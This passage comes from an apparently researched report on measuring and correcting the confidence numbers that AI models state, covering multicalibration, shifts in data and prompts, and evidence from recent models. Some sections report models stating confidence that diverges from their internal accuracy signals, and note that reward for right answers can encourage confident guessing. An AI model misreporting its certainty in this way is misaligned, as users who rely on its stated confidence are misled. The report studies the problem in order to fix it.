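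The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is dangerous because people who ask about rare topics often don't know enough to check the answer themselves.

Models can also be overconfident when they choose a familiar name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports multiple-choice tests in which models were right 45% of the time when they picked an obscure option, but only 3% of the time when they picked a very popular one. Their average confidence stayed between 54% and 59% however popular the option was. This probably has more to do with questions that have a famous wrong answer than with famous topics in general, but a tester who looks for problems only on rare topics would miss this overconfidence.

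Calibration can also differ by language and test difficulty, so both are worth checking. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), LLaMA3 was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language tested. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones.

### Calibration within groups, and multicalibration

One remedy is to require calibration within each named group. In the example, the developer would relabel the answers about common medicines as 96% and those about rare medicines as 60%. This also makes the numbers more informative, improving the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.072.

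The main difficulty is getting enough data. To measure a 60% share to within 5 points, a tester needs about 370 answers about rare medicines at that confidence level. Rare medicines make up a sixth of the questions here, so the tester would need about 2,200 randomly chosen answers. For a topic that makes up 1% of questions, the number rises to about 37,000. A tester needs far fewer answers if they deliberately collect questions on the rare topic, then weight the results by how often users ask about it.

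Confidence numbers can be accurate on average for each named group and still be wrong where groups overlap. For example, a chatbot might mark all its answers 90%, with equal numbers about common medicines for adults, rare medicines for adults, common medicines for children and rare medicines for children. Suppose it is right 98% of the time on common medicines for children and rare ones for adults, but 82% of the time on rare medicines for children and common ones for adults. Each of the four groups (adults, children, common and rare) then averages 90%, but the confidence number is off by 8 points for every combination.

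Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger requirement called multicalibration. Their concern was discrimination. A lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. That number would be calibrated for the community, but it would shut out the members who were likely to repay. Multicalibration requires approximate calibration in every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. For right and wrong answers, the condition is roughly

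|share right among answers in group S with confidence v − v| ≤ α, for every group S in the collection and every confidence v

Here α is the error the developer will tolerate. For example, the collection could contain every combination of four known facts about a case, as long as no group is too small.

The procedure for achieving multicalibration searches for a group and a confidence level where the gap between the stated confidence and the observed share is too large, moves those numbers to the observed share, and repeats until no large gap remains. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process has to end. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, and that if it changes the original predictions a lot, the changes improve them.

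Adding groups to the collection requires little extra data, because the bound on the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Small groups and small tolerances require much more. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settled how the amount of data depends on the error. If ε is the largest ECE allowed in any group, weighted by the group's size, the data needed grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for calibration on average. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four. With the original 2017 method, it took about 128 times as much. For a short, fixed list of groups, the data needed grows only as 1/ε², though the constant factor can be large.

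In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) tested recalibration by topic on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It worked better than recalibrating across all topics together on all four of their question sets. On one of them, the Brier score fell from 0.137 to 0.127.

Correcting confidence by topic still left some numbers misleading. After the correction, 87 answers about computer security had confidence between 70% and 80%. Their average confidence was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% that were right. But in 34 of those answers, the model had seriously considered more than one option in its written reasoning, and only half of those were right. Of the other 53, 90.6% were right. With so few answers, the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group is too large to be chance. Grouping answers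 by their reasoning as well as by topic cut the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15%, depending on the question set.

### Why nobody can verify the number for one answer

A developer could keep splitting the groups until each one held a single answer, but then no group would have a meaningful share of correct answers to compare with a 90% confidence number.

More data wouldn't fully solve this problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half the days at random before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Weather records would look the same in both worlds. Similarly, a chatbot might have a 90% chance of getting each question right, or it might always get the same 90% of questions right and the other 10%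 wrong. A test that asks each question once can't distinguish between these cases. Asking each question many times could, but only if the tester already knows the right answer, and a user who knew it wouldn't need the confidence number.

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a general limit on testing forecasts of quantities when cases never repeat exactly. If a forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same case and sometimes passes a test, there is a possible world in which its individual forecasts are badly wrong and it passes that test at least as often. The paper avoids this limit by adding randomness to the forecasts, but then the same case gets a different forecast each time, which is of little use to someone who sees only one. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a related limit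 for yes-or-no outcomes: without assumptions about the data, no valid range for one case's probability can be narrower than a certain minimum.

So any number for one answer has to be based on the chatbot's success rate across a group of questions, and the parent's question belongs to many groups. It is about a rare medicine, a child and a dose, and the chatbot may have a different success rate for each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (2014) concludes that the problem has no unambiguous solution, although people can often make and defend a reasonable choice of group.

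Roth and colleagues offer a practical way to reconcile two confidence systems that disagree substantially about many answers. A tester collects answers on which they disagree and checks which system's confidence is closer to the share that are correct. At least one system will be wrong, and correcting it lowers its squared error. Repeating this brings the two systems into agreement on almost all answers, but the numbers they agree on may still be wrong.

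### Calibrated groups get unequal errors

With the corrected numbers, every answer about a rare medicine gets 60% confidence, including the right ones. Users might find this unfair. Could the developer also give right answers the same average confidence in both groups, and do the same for wrong answers?

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examines a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will be arrested again. Critics had pointed out that Black defendants who were not arrested again got higher risk scores than white defendants who were also not arrested again. Others replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. The paper proves that a program can have both calibration within groups and equal average scores across groups for people with the same outcome only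 in special cases.

The proof is short. Let μ be the share of answers in a group that are right, y the average confidence on right answers, and x the average confidence on wrong ones. Calibration makes the group's average confidence equal to μ, so

(1 − μ)x + μy = μ, or x = (1 − y) × μ / (1 − μ)

The chatbot answers 96% of questions about common medicines correctly (μ = 0.96), so x = 24(1 − y), where x is its average confidence in wrong answers and y is its average confidence in right ones. For rare medicines, μ is 0.60, so x = 1.5(1 − y). If right answers average 98% confidence in both groups, wrong answers must average 48% for common medicines and 3% for rare ones. Both averages can match across the two groups only if the chatbot gives every right answer 100% confidence and every wrong answer 0%.

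The other exception is when both groups have the same share of right answers, because then the two lines are the same. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even a system that only nearly meets all the conditions must be nearly perfect or have nearly equal shares in the two groups.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example in which the inequality is harmless. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rains in each city, yet on sunny days the forecast chance of rain is 80% in the first city and 20% in the second.

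For confidence numbers, calibration within groups is usually the better choice, because the user needs to know how likely the answer is to be right. The developer should still check what happens to right answers in the weaker group. If the chatbot withholds every answer with confidence below 80%, the parent asking about rare medicines gets no answers, including the 60% that would have been right.

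### When the questions change

If the chatbot becomes popular with specialist clinics and half its questions are about rare medicines, answers marked 90% will be right only 78% of the time, even though the chatbot itself hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues note that forecasters calibrated only on average are no longer guaranteed to be calibrated when the mix of cases changes. The separate numbers of 96% and 60% would still be correct, which is another reason to calibrate within groups.

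Confidence numbers that passed a test become unreliable if the correct answers change. If a regulator halves the maximum dose of a common medicine and the chatbot keeps giving the old one with 96% confidence, both the dose and the 96% are wrong. Reweighting the old test results can't fix this, because they all count the old dose as correct.

A correction that works on familiar data can also fail on other data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested several methods on languages and subjects that differed from their calibration data. One variant had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when the type of maths question changed. Another variant did better, with an average ECE of 0.08 across changes of language, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.

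Li, Khandelwal and Guu tried to adapt the confidence numbers to a new mix of subjects without grading new answers. They trained a second model to predict the right correction from 20 ungraded questions from that mix. For one large model, this cut the calibration error by 16% compared with a standard correction, but most of the error remained.

### When the prompt or the model changes

The numbers can also change when the questions and answers stay the same. Kim and Kang showed that this can reverse a comparison between two kinds of confidence.

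The evidence comes from the experiment in the previous section that showed the shift in token probability. The five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, also stated how likely each guess was to be right. Kim and Kang compared the same verbalized confidence with the guess's token probability after the bare question and after the original prompt. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had between 734 and 1,155 usable answers.

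The table shows how this affected the gap between verbalized confidence and token probability, measured by ECE and by AUROC, the discrimination score:

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the gap after the bare question | 0.304 | 0.145 |
| Average change in the gap after the original prompt | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Combinations where the change was clearly not chance | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
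| Combinations where the better kind of confidence clearly switched | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Changing the text used to measure token probability shifted the gap between it and verbalized confidence by about as much as the gap itself. For AUROC, the shift was in the same direction in all 20 combinations. Verbalized confidence scored 0.702 on average, while token probability scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. A researcher could therefore report either method as the better one, depending on which text they chose.

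The average ECE of token probability was almost identical in the two conditions, at 0.309 and 0.308, but those averages don't show the switch from underconfidence to overconfidence. The original prompt usually gave the lower ECE where accuracy was above 50%, but never where accuracy was below 50%.

The wording of the instruction mattered most. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess changed the results a lot, while moving the word "Answer" from the end of the question to the start of the reply changed them little. When Kim and Kang used the short-guess instruction as the baseline instead of the bare question, the shift fell to 0.113 for ECE and 0.050 for AUROC, with no clear reversals. The main result therefore depends partly on how much instruction the baseline prompt includes. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, but it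 was small for four of the five original models when they chose from lettered options. The study didn't cover closed commercial models, long answers or models that reason before they answer.

Verbalized confidence wasn't stable either. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked only for the probability, confidence in a correct answer was 11 points higher under its standard name than under an accepted alternative. Confidence in the standard correct answer was only about 6 points higher than in a plausible wrong one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own rather than the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model.

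Confidence scores based on agreement between repeated answers can be too low when a question has several right answers, because the model may give a different one each time. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that accuracy rose with the number of correct answers while confidence fell. Methods that were among the best on questions with one right answer became severely miscalibrated when the test also included questions with several.

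There is less direct evidence about new model versions, but Kim and Kang's results are suggestive. On the lettered questions, the change of prompt moved the ECE gap for Qwen2.5-7B by 0.010 on one question set and 0.031 on the other. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it moved the gap by 0.343 and 0.148, even though the newer model was more accurate on both sets. The two models differ in size as well as age, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an update. It still shows that the same change of prompt can affect a more accurate successor very differently, and a developer who checked only accuracy would miss this.

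### A checking protocol for systems in use

These failures call for different checks, and a single test before release covers only some of them.

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Test with the deployed prompt, settings and interface | Numbers that are calibrated only under laboratory conditions |
| Break the results down by topic, difficulty, language and user group | Opposite errors that cancel in the average |
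| Use recent questions and grade them against current sources | Changes in what users ask or in what is right |
| Repeat the test after every change to the model, prompt or search tool | Corrections that no longer fit the system |
| Grade a random sample of answers every week | Changes that happen between tests |

A test of the interface should record exactly what users see. If the chatbot hides answers with confidence below 80%, the test should report calibration for the answers it shows. If the chatbot rounds 86% to 90%, the test should use 90%.

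The developer should choose the groups before looking at the results and include some that overlap, such as children and rare medicines. A surprising gap in a small group may be a false alarm, so the developer should check it on a second sample before correcting it.

After an update, it helps to run the old and new versions on the same questions, so that any difference in results comes from the system and not the questions. The developer also needs some new questions, because the old ones may be in the new model's training data.

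Weekly grading should use randomly chosen answers, not complaints, because users report only the errors they notice. A small sample is enough to catch a big change. Suppose a developer grades 100 answers marked 90% each week and investigates if 16 or more are wrong. A calibrated chatbot would trigger an investigation about one week in 25. If accuracy fell to 78%, it would trigger one in more than nine weeks out of ten. But if accuracy fell only on rare medicines, from 60% to 40%, the expected number of errors would rise from 10 to about 13. The count would usually stay below 16, so rare topics need their own weekly sample.

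Some failures would get past all of these checks. The developer can't break down results by a group that nobody has thought of or recorded, such as patients with an unusual combination of illnesses. A sudden change does harm before there are enough graded answers to reveal it. If the reference source is wrong, a chatbot that repeats the mistake will be marked right in every test. Even if the numbers pass for every group, the parent still can't know whether today's answer is wrong.

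## How well calibrated are the numbers that current AI systems give?

The size and direction of the calibration error vary with the model and the task. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, gave confidence numbers that were too low when it named the human author of a text and too high when it named the AI model that wrote one.

### Token probabilities, stated numbers and hedging words

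The widest comparison is *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models*, which covers 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models answered MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. Tao and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: from the token probability, from a number the model stated, and from the hedging in its wording ("probably", "might"). Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored the hedging in each response.

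The score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long responses didn't get tiny scores. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, their product is 0.405, and the score is the cube root of that, 0.74.

Hedging words scored best on both ECE and AUROC. Earlier debate was mostly about the other two methods, and *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence on both sides. The new result doesn't settle that debate, because the prompt asked for brief reasoning as well as an answer. The token probability therefore probably reflected both how predictable the model's phrasing was and how confident it was in its choice. Kim and Kang showed that a different prompt can reverse this kind of comparison.

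Accuracy did not reliably predict calibration. GPT-4.1 was among the more accurate models but had poorly calibrated confidence, while Qwen3-235B was less accurate but had more reliable confidence. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models generally did better, although the gains levelled off and the 8-billion-parameter version was already competitive. The confidence of the two smallest versions was often close to guessing.

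Confidence was also more reliable in subjects that depend on reasoning, such as maths, than in those that depend on recalling facts, such as law and history. A medicine dose is mostly a fact to recall, so the confidence number given to the parent in our example is probably less reliable. The study tested models from spring 2025 or earlier, so its rankings of them are out of date.

### Can users rely on hedging words?

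"Probably" has no fixed value, so testers have to convert it into a number before testing it. "I am not very sure", for example, might become 0.3. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual ways to do this: people assign a value to each phrase, a program learns the values from a small set of graded answers, or another language model interprets the phrase in context. A good result for hedging words therefore depends partly on the conversion method.

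In the 80-model study, some small models got a misleadingly high AUROC for hedging, even though their wording expressed no real doubt. Small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the judge model tended to score those responses as very uncertain. Many of those responses were wrong, which raised the AUROC.

Independent evidence supports hedging, though. Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for its confidence in several formats on five sets of questions. When the model hedged in its own words and GPT-4o scored the result, the average ECE was 0.19 and the AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.28 and 0.59 for percentages. When the model had to choose between "high", "medium" and "low", the AUROC fell to 0.57, so the advantage seems to come from free wording rather than from simply using words instead of numbers.

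*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results from 30 models and 10 tasks. The confidence that models expressed in words matched their internal confidence signals only weakly from one answer to the next. Prompts that encouraged a confident attitude raised the expressed confidence without improving the match. These results are compatible with the 80-model study, which compared hedging with whether answers were right, because a model's internal confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. But they suggest that hedging is affected by things other than the model's chance of being right.

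*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank probability words in much the same order as people do, but don't share people's calibration. If a chatbot tells a parent "I'm fairly sure" about a dose, the parent can reasonably take that as a better sign than "I'm not certain". But someone would have to grade many "fairly sure" answers to find out what percentage the phrase stands for.

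### Reading laboratory images and marking essays

Newer models have done badly on some harder tasks. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 161 questions about images that life scientists read at work, such as gel blots, cell counts and maps of DNA. Scientists in the relevant fields find these questions straightforward, but the best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were right 26.5% of the time.

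In a separate run, the models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "likely correct" and 5 meant that little meaningful uncertainty remained. For every model, answers rated 4 or 5 were right at most 30% of the time. An ECE can't be computed because the scale doesn't use percentages, but answers rated "likely correct" should be right more often than that.

The ratings were still somewhat informative. For seven of the nine models reported, answers rated 4 or 5 were right about 6 to 20 percentage points more often than lower-rated answers. The other two, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, rated more than 96% of their answers 4 or 5, which left too few lower-rated answers for a comparison.

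The models gave these ratings without using tools. When Claude Opus 5 could run code to crop, enlarge and measure the images, its accuracy rose from 24% to about 65%. A rating of 4 might be much closer to the model's actual accuracy in that setting, but that would have to be tested separately.

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) reports a different failure. Three models marked psychology assignments from three British universities and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every mark. The researchers checked these confidence numbers on 153 assignments, which each model marked under 27 prompts, producing about 4,100 numbers per model.

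| Model | Average confidence | Most common number | Share of answers with that number | Correlation with size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 62 | 56% | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 85 | 47% | 0.049 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 78 | 39% | 0.113 |

Useful confidence ratings would fall as errors grew, so the correlation between them would be clearly negative. The correlation was zero for Claude, and for the other two models, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. Each model gave roughly the same rating to strong and weak essays, and Corsi and colleagues left the ratings out of the rest of their analysis.

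It is hard to say how far these confidence numbers were too high, because a mark can be exactly right or only close. On another 608 assignments, the models matched the human mark about 16% of the time, came within three marks about a third of the time, and chose the same degree class 42% to 44% of the time. All three average confidences are well above even 44%. Some of the disagreement comes from variation in human marking, since two people marking the same work often disagree as well.

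Having the models mark the same work again wouldn't have exposed the errors. When each model marked 165 assignments five times, Claude and Gemini gave the same degree class every time for at least 98% of the assignments, and GPT did so for 87%. A confidence score based on agreement between repeats would have been close to 100%, even though the marks often differed from the human ones. The researchers had set the models' randomness to its minimum, so repeats might vary more in an ordinary chatbot.

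### Naming the author of a text

The best recent evidence on several of the newest models comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). Models had to identify who wrote a single text and give a confidence from 0 to 1. The table covers about 3,100 recent stories, research papers, peer reviews and Reddit comments.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy when confidence was 25% or more |
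|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8% | 5.4% | 7.4% |

The two Claude models were underconfident and the other four were overconfident, DeepSeek by 37 points. The test didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra.

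Fable's numbers were too low, but they separated right answers from wrong ones very well. It gave a quarter of its answers a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were right. The table implies that only about 7% of the rest were right. A developer could fix much of the miscalibration by relabelling the numbers. DeepSeek gave 72% of its answers a confidence of at least 25%, and nearly all of those were wrong.

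Averages also don't show how often a model is wrong with high confidence. Fable named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.3% for Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek.

The smaller gaps in the table depend on the mix of texts. A detector classified about half of the peer reviews as AI-written, and the models almost never named the right person for those reviews. With fewer of them, accuracy would have been higher for every model, and a slightly overconfident model might have looked well calibrated.

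In the same study, Desai and colleagues also asked models to identify the exact version of the AI system that had written a text. Fable was overconfident on this task. On 973 texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, its confidence averaged at least 39%. The researchers don't report its exact-version accuracy on those texts alone, but it can't have been above 16%, because 11 of the 13 models that wrote them came out in 2026, and Fable identified the exact version for only one text by any model released that year.

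Users can't correct every number with a general rule such as "Claude is underconfident" or "Gemini is overconfident." Fable's numbers would need to be raised for human authors and lowered for AI versions, even though the two tasks used nearly the same prompt.

### What causes the errors?

A common explanation for high stated confidence is training on human preferences. After a model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it using example answers and people's judgements about which answers are better. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the model learns to sound sure. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work that supports this explanation, and some of their own figures fit it. Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence averaged 88% after this later training, compared with 19% to 52% without it, depending on the experiment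 and the questions.

But higher confidence doesn't always mean worse calibration. In the 80-model study, Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC after the later training for all three kinds of confidence. That may only be because the models were bad at following a request for a number before that training. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found that instruction-tuned models often remained overconfident, so the later training doesn't reliably fix the problem. None of these comparisons separates the effect of training on human preferences from the effects of other changes made at the same stage.

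Training that rewards right answers could also make a model's confidence numbers less accurate. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, whether the model gives its confidence as 30% or 99%. The reward therefore encourages guessing but does not encourage accurate confidence numbers.

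If this were the main cause, reasoning models should be especially overconfident, because developers train them heavily on problems with checkable answers. But Tao and colleagues found that models in reasoning mode were better calibrated, and the share of highly overconfident answers was more than 20% lower. Writing out the reasoning may have improved calibration enough to hide some harm from the reward. A fair test would compare two reasoning models that differ only in whether their reward depends on the stated confidence.

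A third suggestion is that models imitate confident text. People rarely attach a probability to what they write, so a model learns mostly from people who sound certain. The near-constant numbers in the marking study seem to fit this explanation, as does the finding that models copy the order of people's probability words without the calibration. But testing it would require changing the text a model learns from, and no experiment described here did that. Imitating confident writers also can't explain why Fable was underconfident about human authors.

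The stated number is sometimes more than a stock phrase. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found information about confidence inside a model at the colon just before the number, many layers before the model produced the number.

### Does the model hold a better signal than it reports?

Miao and Ungar studied three families of open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Miao and Ungar looked for one weighted sum of these numbers that predicts how often the model gets a question right, and another that predicts the confidence it will state. Each weighted sum corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations.

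In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction accounted for up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and another accounted for up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0). The model therefore contained usable information about its accuracy, but its stated confidence depended mostly on other things.

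When Miao and Ungar pushed Llama's activations along the second direction in the middle of a response, its average stated confidence on maths questions ranged from 18% at one extreme to 86% at the other. They then built a correction that reads the accuracy signal and then pushes the stated confidence to match it. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The correction requires access to the model's activations, so a developer could use it but a chatbot user couldn't.

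The right angle is weaker evidence than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, and two perpendicular weighted sums can still rise and fall together if the activations are correlated. The relationship between the directions also depended on the prompt. With a second method of finding them, their similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. Most users would ask for the answer and the confidence rating together.

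*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that stated confidence and a calibrated internal measure were largely separate. But in that experiment, the activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the calibrated measure scored 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5. If that is typical, a model that reported its internal signal perfectly would still miss most of its own errors. Studies may have reached different results because they used different models and questions, so the gain from better reporting has to be measured case by case.

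### ConfTuner: training with a scoring rule

A developer can also train the model to state better numbers, but nobody knows the true probability that a particular answer is right, so there is no correct number to train it on. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early attempt, used the model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions as the target, according to Li and colleagues. This target treats every question in the group as equally hard.

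ConfTuner, the method Li and colleagues proposed, needs only answers graded right or wrong. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:". At that point, ConfTuner extracts the token probabilities of the 101 numbers from 0 to 100 and rescales them to add up to one. It then calculates this penalty:

penalty = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the probability that the model writes the number i, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the average Brier score of the numbers the model might write, weighted by qᵢ.

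Suppose the answer was wrong, and the model had an 80% chance of writing 90 and a 20% chance of writing 40. The average penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.16, or 0.68. If the chances were equal, it would be about 0.49. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write 40 and less likely to write 90, and it does the reverse after a right answer.

Like the ordinary Brier score, this penalty is a proper scoring rule. Li and colleagues prove that it is lowest on average when the model always writes the number closest to the true probability. If two thirds of a certain kind of answer are right, that number is 67.

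Three small models were trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table shows average results on four other sets of questions, which the models had not seen in this training.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
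| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Unlike temperature scaling, ConfTuner also improved the AUROC, so the numbers better separated right answers from wrong ones. The training also improved calibration when Llama hedged freely, lowering its average ECE on all five sets from 0.19 to 0.15.

A trained Llama model could also estimate how likely another system's answers were to be correct. For answers from GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, its estimates had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own numbers. This approach could help a company that builds a medicine chatbot on a model it can't retrain.

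The gains were uneven. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04, but Qwen's fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, even though it had trained on this kind of question. On a set of school maths problems, Qwen's ECE didn't improve. The proof describes the best possible outcome of training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data, the model's design and the training process affect how close a real model gets to it.

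The results also don't show how well the method works in more complex conversations. The models tested were small and dated from 2024, and most of the questions had short answers that were easy to grade. For a reply with several claims, a developer would first have to decide what the confidence number covers. Even on the short-answer questions, the trained models gave a right answer a higher number than a wrong one only about two-thirds of the time.

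## Can familiarity, evidence and novelty be measured separately?

Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays gives a patient a 60% chance of pneumonia. The patient might have an uncommon form of the disease that shows clearly on the image, but the program trained on only a dozen similar cases. Or the program might have trained on thousands of similar images, all with a cloudy patch that was pneumonia in 60% of cases and fluid from heart failure in the rest. Or the image might be ordinary except for its contrast, which is different because the hospital installed a new scanner last week.

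Training-data familiarity is low when the program was trained on few similar cases. Feature evidence is weak when the features of a case barely favour one answer over another, as when a cloudy patch fits two diagnoses. Situational novelty arises when the conditions of use differ from those in which the developer trained and tested the program, as with a new scanner.

The doctor should react differently to each. A blood test might show what the cloudy patch is. For the uncommon disease, a specialist who has seen more of it would help, and the developer could collect more images. The hospital needs to test the program on images from the new scanner before relying on any of its numbers, including the reassuring ones. The distinction can also affect what users think of a system. Harris, Capiola and colleagues found in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant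 Criteria* that people rated a classifier's workings as clearer when its low-confidence errors were on animals outside its training categories.

### A familiar image in a new situation

The three sources often occur together, because images from a new scanner also tend to look less like the training images. But they can also occur entirely separately.

Suppose half of the patients in the training data had pneumonia, and a certain kind of image is 1.5 times as common among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it. For such an image, the chance of pneumonia is 1.5 / (1.5 + 1), or 60%. A screening clinic then starts using the program, and only 5% of its patients have pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia for the same image are now 1.5 × 5/95, or a chance of about 7%.

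The clinic's image could match a training image pixel for pixel. The training data contained plenty of similar cases, and the features favour pneumonia by the same factor as before, but the 60% estimate is far too high. No calculation that uses only the image can detect this kind of novelty, so the clinic needs other information, such as where the program is running, which scanner made the image, and how many patients turn out to be ill.

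A case can also be unfamiliar to the model even though nothing about the situation has changed. An example is a patient with a rare disease, scanned on the usual machine at one of the hospitals that supplied the training data.

### Measuring familiarity

A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces an answer. The simplest measure of familiarity is the distance between the new image's features and those of the training images, such as the average distance to the ten nearest.

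Plain distance treats all features alike, even though some vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new case's list of features, μ is the average list for one category of training cases, and Σ describes how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, d² is the sum of the squares of each feature's distance from its average, measured in standard deviations. For example, if a case lies 10 units from the average on each of two features, with standard deviations of 10 and 2, it is one standard deviation away on the first and five on the second, so d² is 1 + 25, or 26. With several categories, the program uses the distance to the nearest one.

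Density is a related measure of how closely the training cases cluster around the new one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that it depends on how the data are described. Replacing a measurement with its logarithm changes the densities and can change how the cases rank by density, although the cases are the same. A better density model can also be worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Li, Lu and colleagues modelled the features of photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. As they deliberately made the model fit worse, it got steadily better at picking out images from other collections.

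For a language model, the closest equivalent is how often a fact appears in the training text. A developer with access to that text can separately count mentions of a medicine and passages that give its dose for children. The second count matters more to a parent who asks about a dose.

### Measuring evidence

The usual measure of feature evidence is the margin between the top answer's probability and the runner-up's. A diagnosis at 60% leads by 20 points if the only alternative is at 40%, but by 40 points if two alternatives are at 20% each.

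A margin comes from the network's own output, so it is small both when the image is ambiguous and when the network has learned too little to read it. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, tried to separate these by having the network output an amount of evidence for each category instead of a probability. If there are K categories and eₖ is the evidence for category k, then

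S = Σ (eₖ + 1)

probability of k = (eₖ + 1) / S

uncertainty = K / S

The uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks as the total evidence grows. In one of the paper's examples, a network that sorts images into ten categories has 40 units of evidence for one category and none for the others. S is then 40 + 10 = 50, the probability of the favoured category is (40 + 1)/50, or 82%, and the uncertainty is 10/50, or 0.2.

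With two categories, the same 60% can go with very different amounts of evidence:

| Evidence for pneumonia | Evidence against | Probability of pneumonia | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 39 | 60% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 60% | 0.40 |

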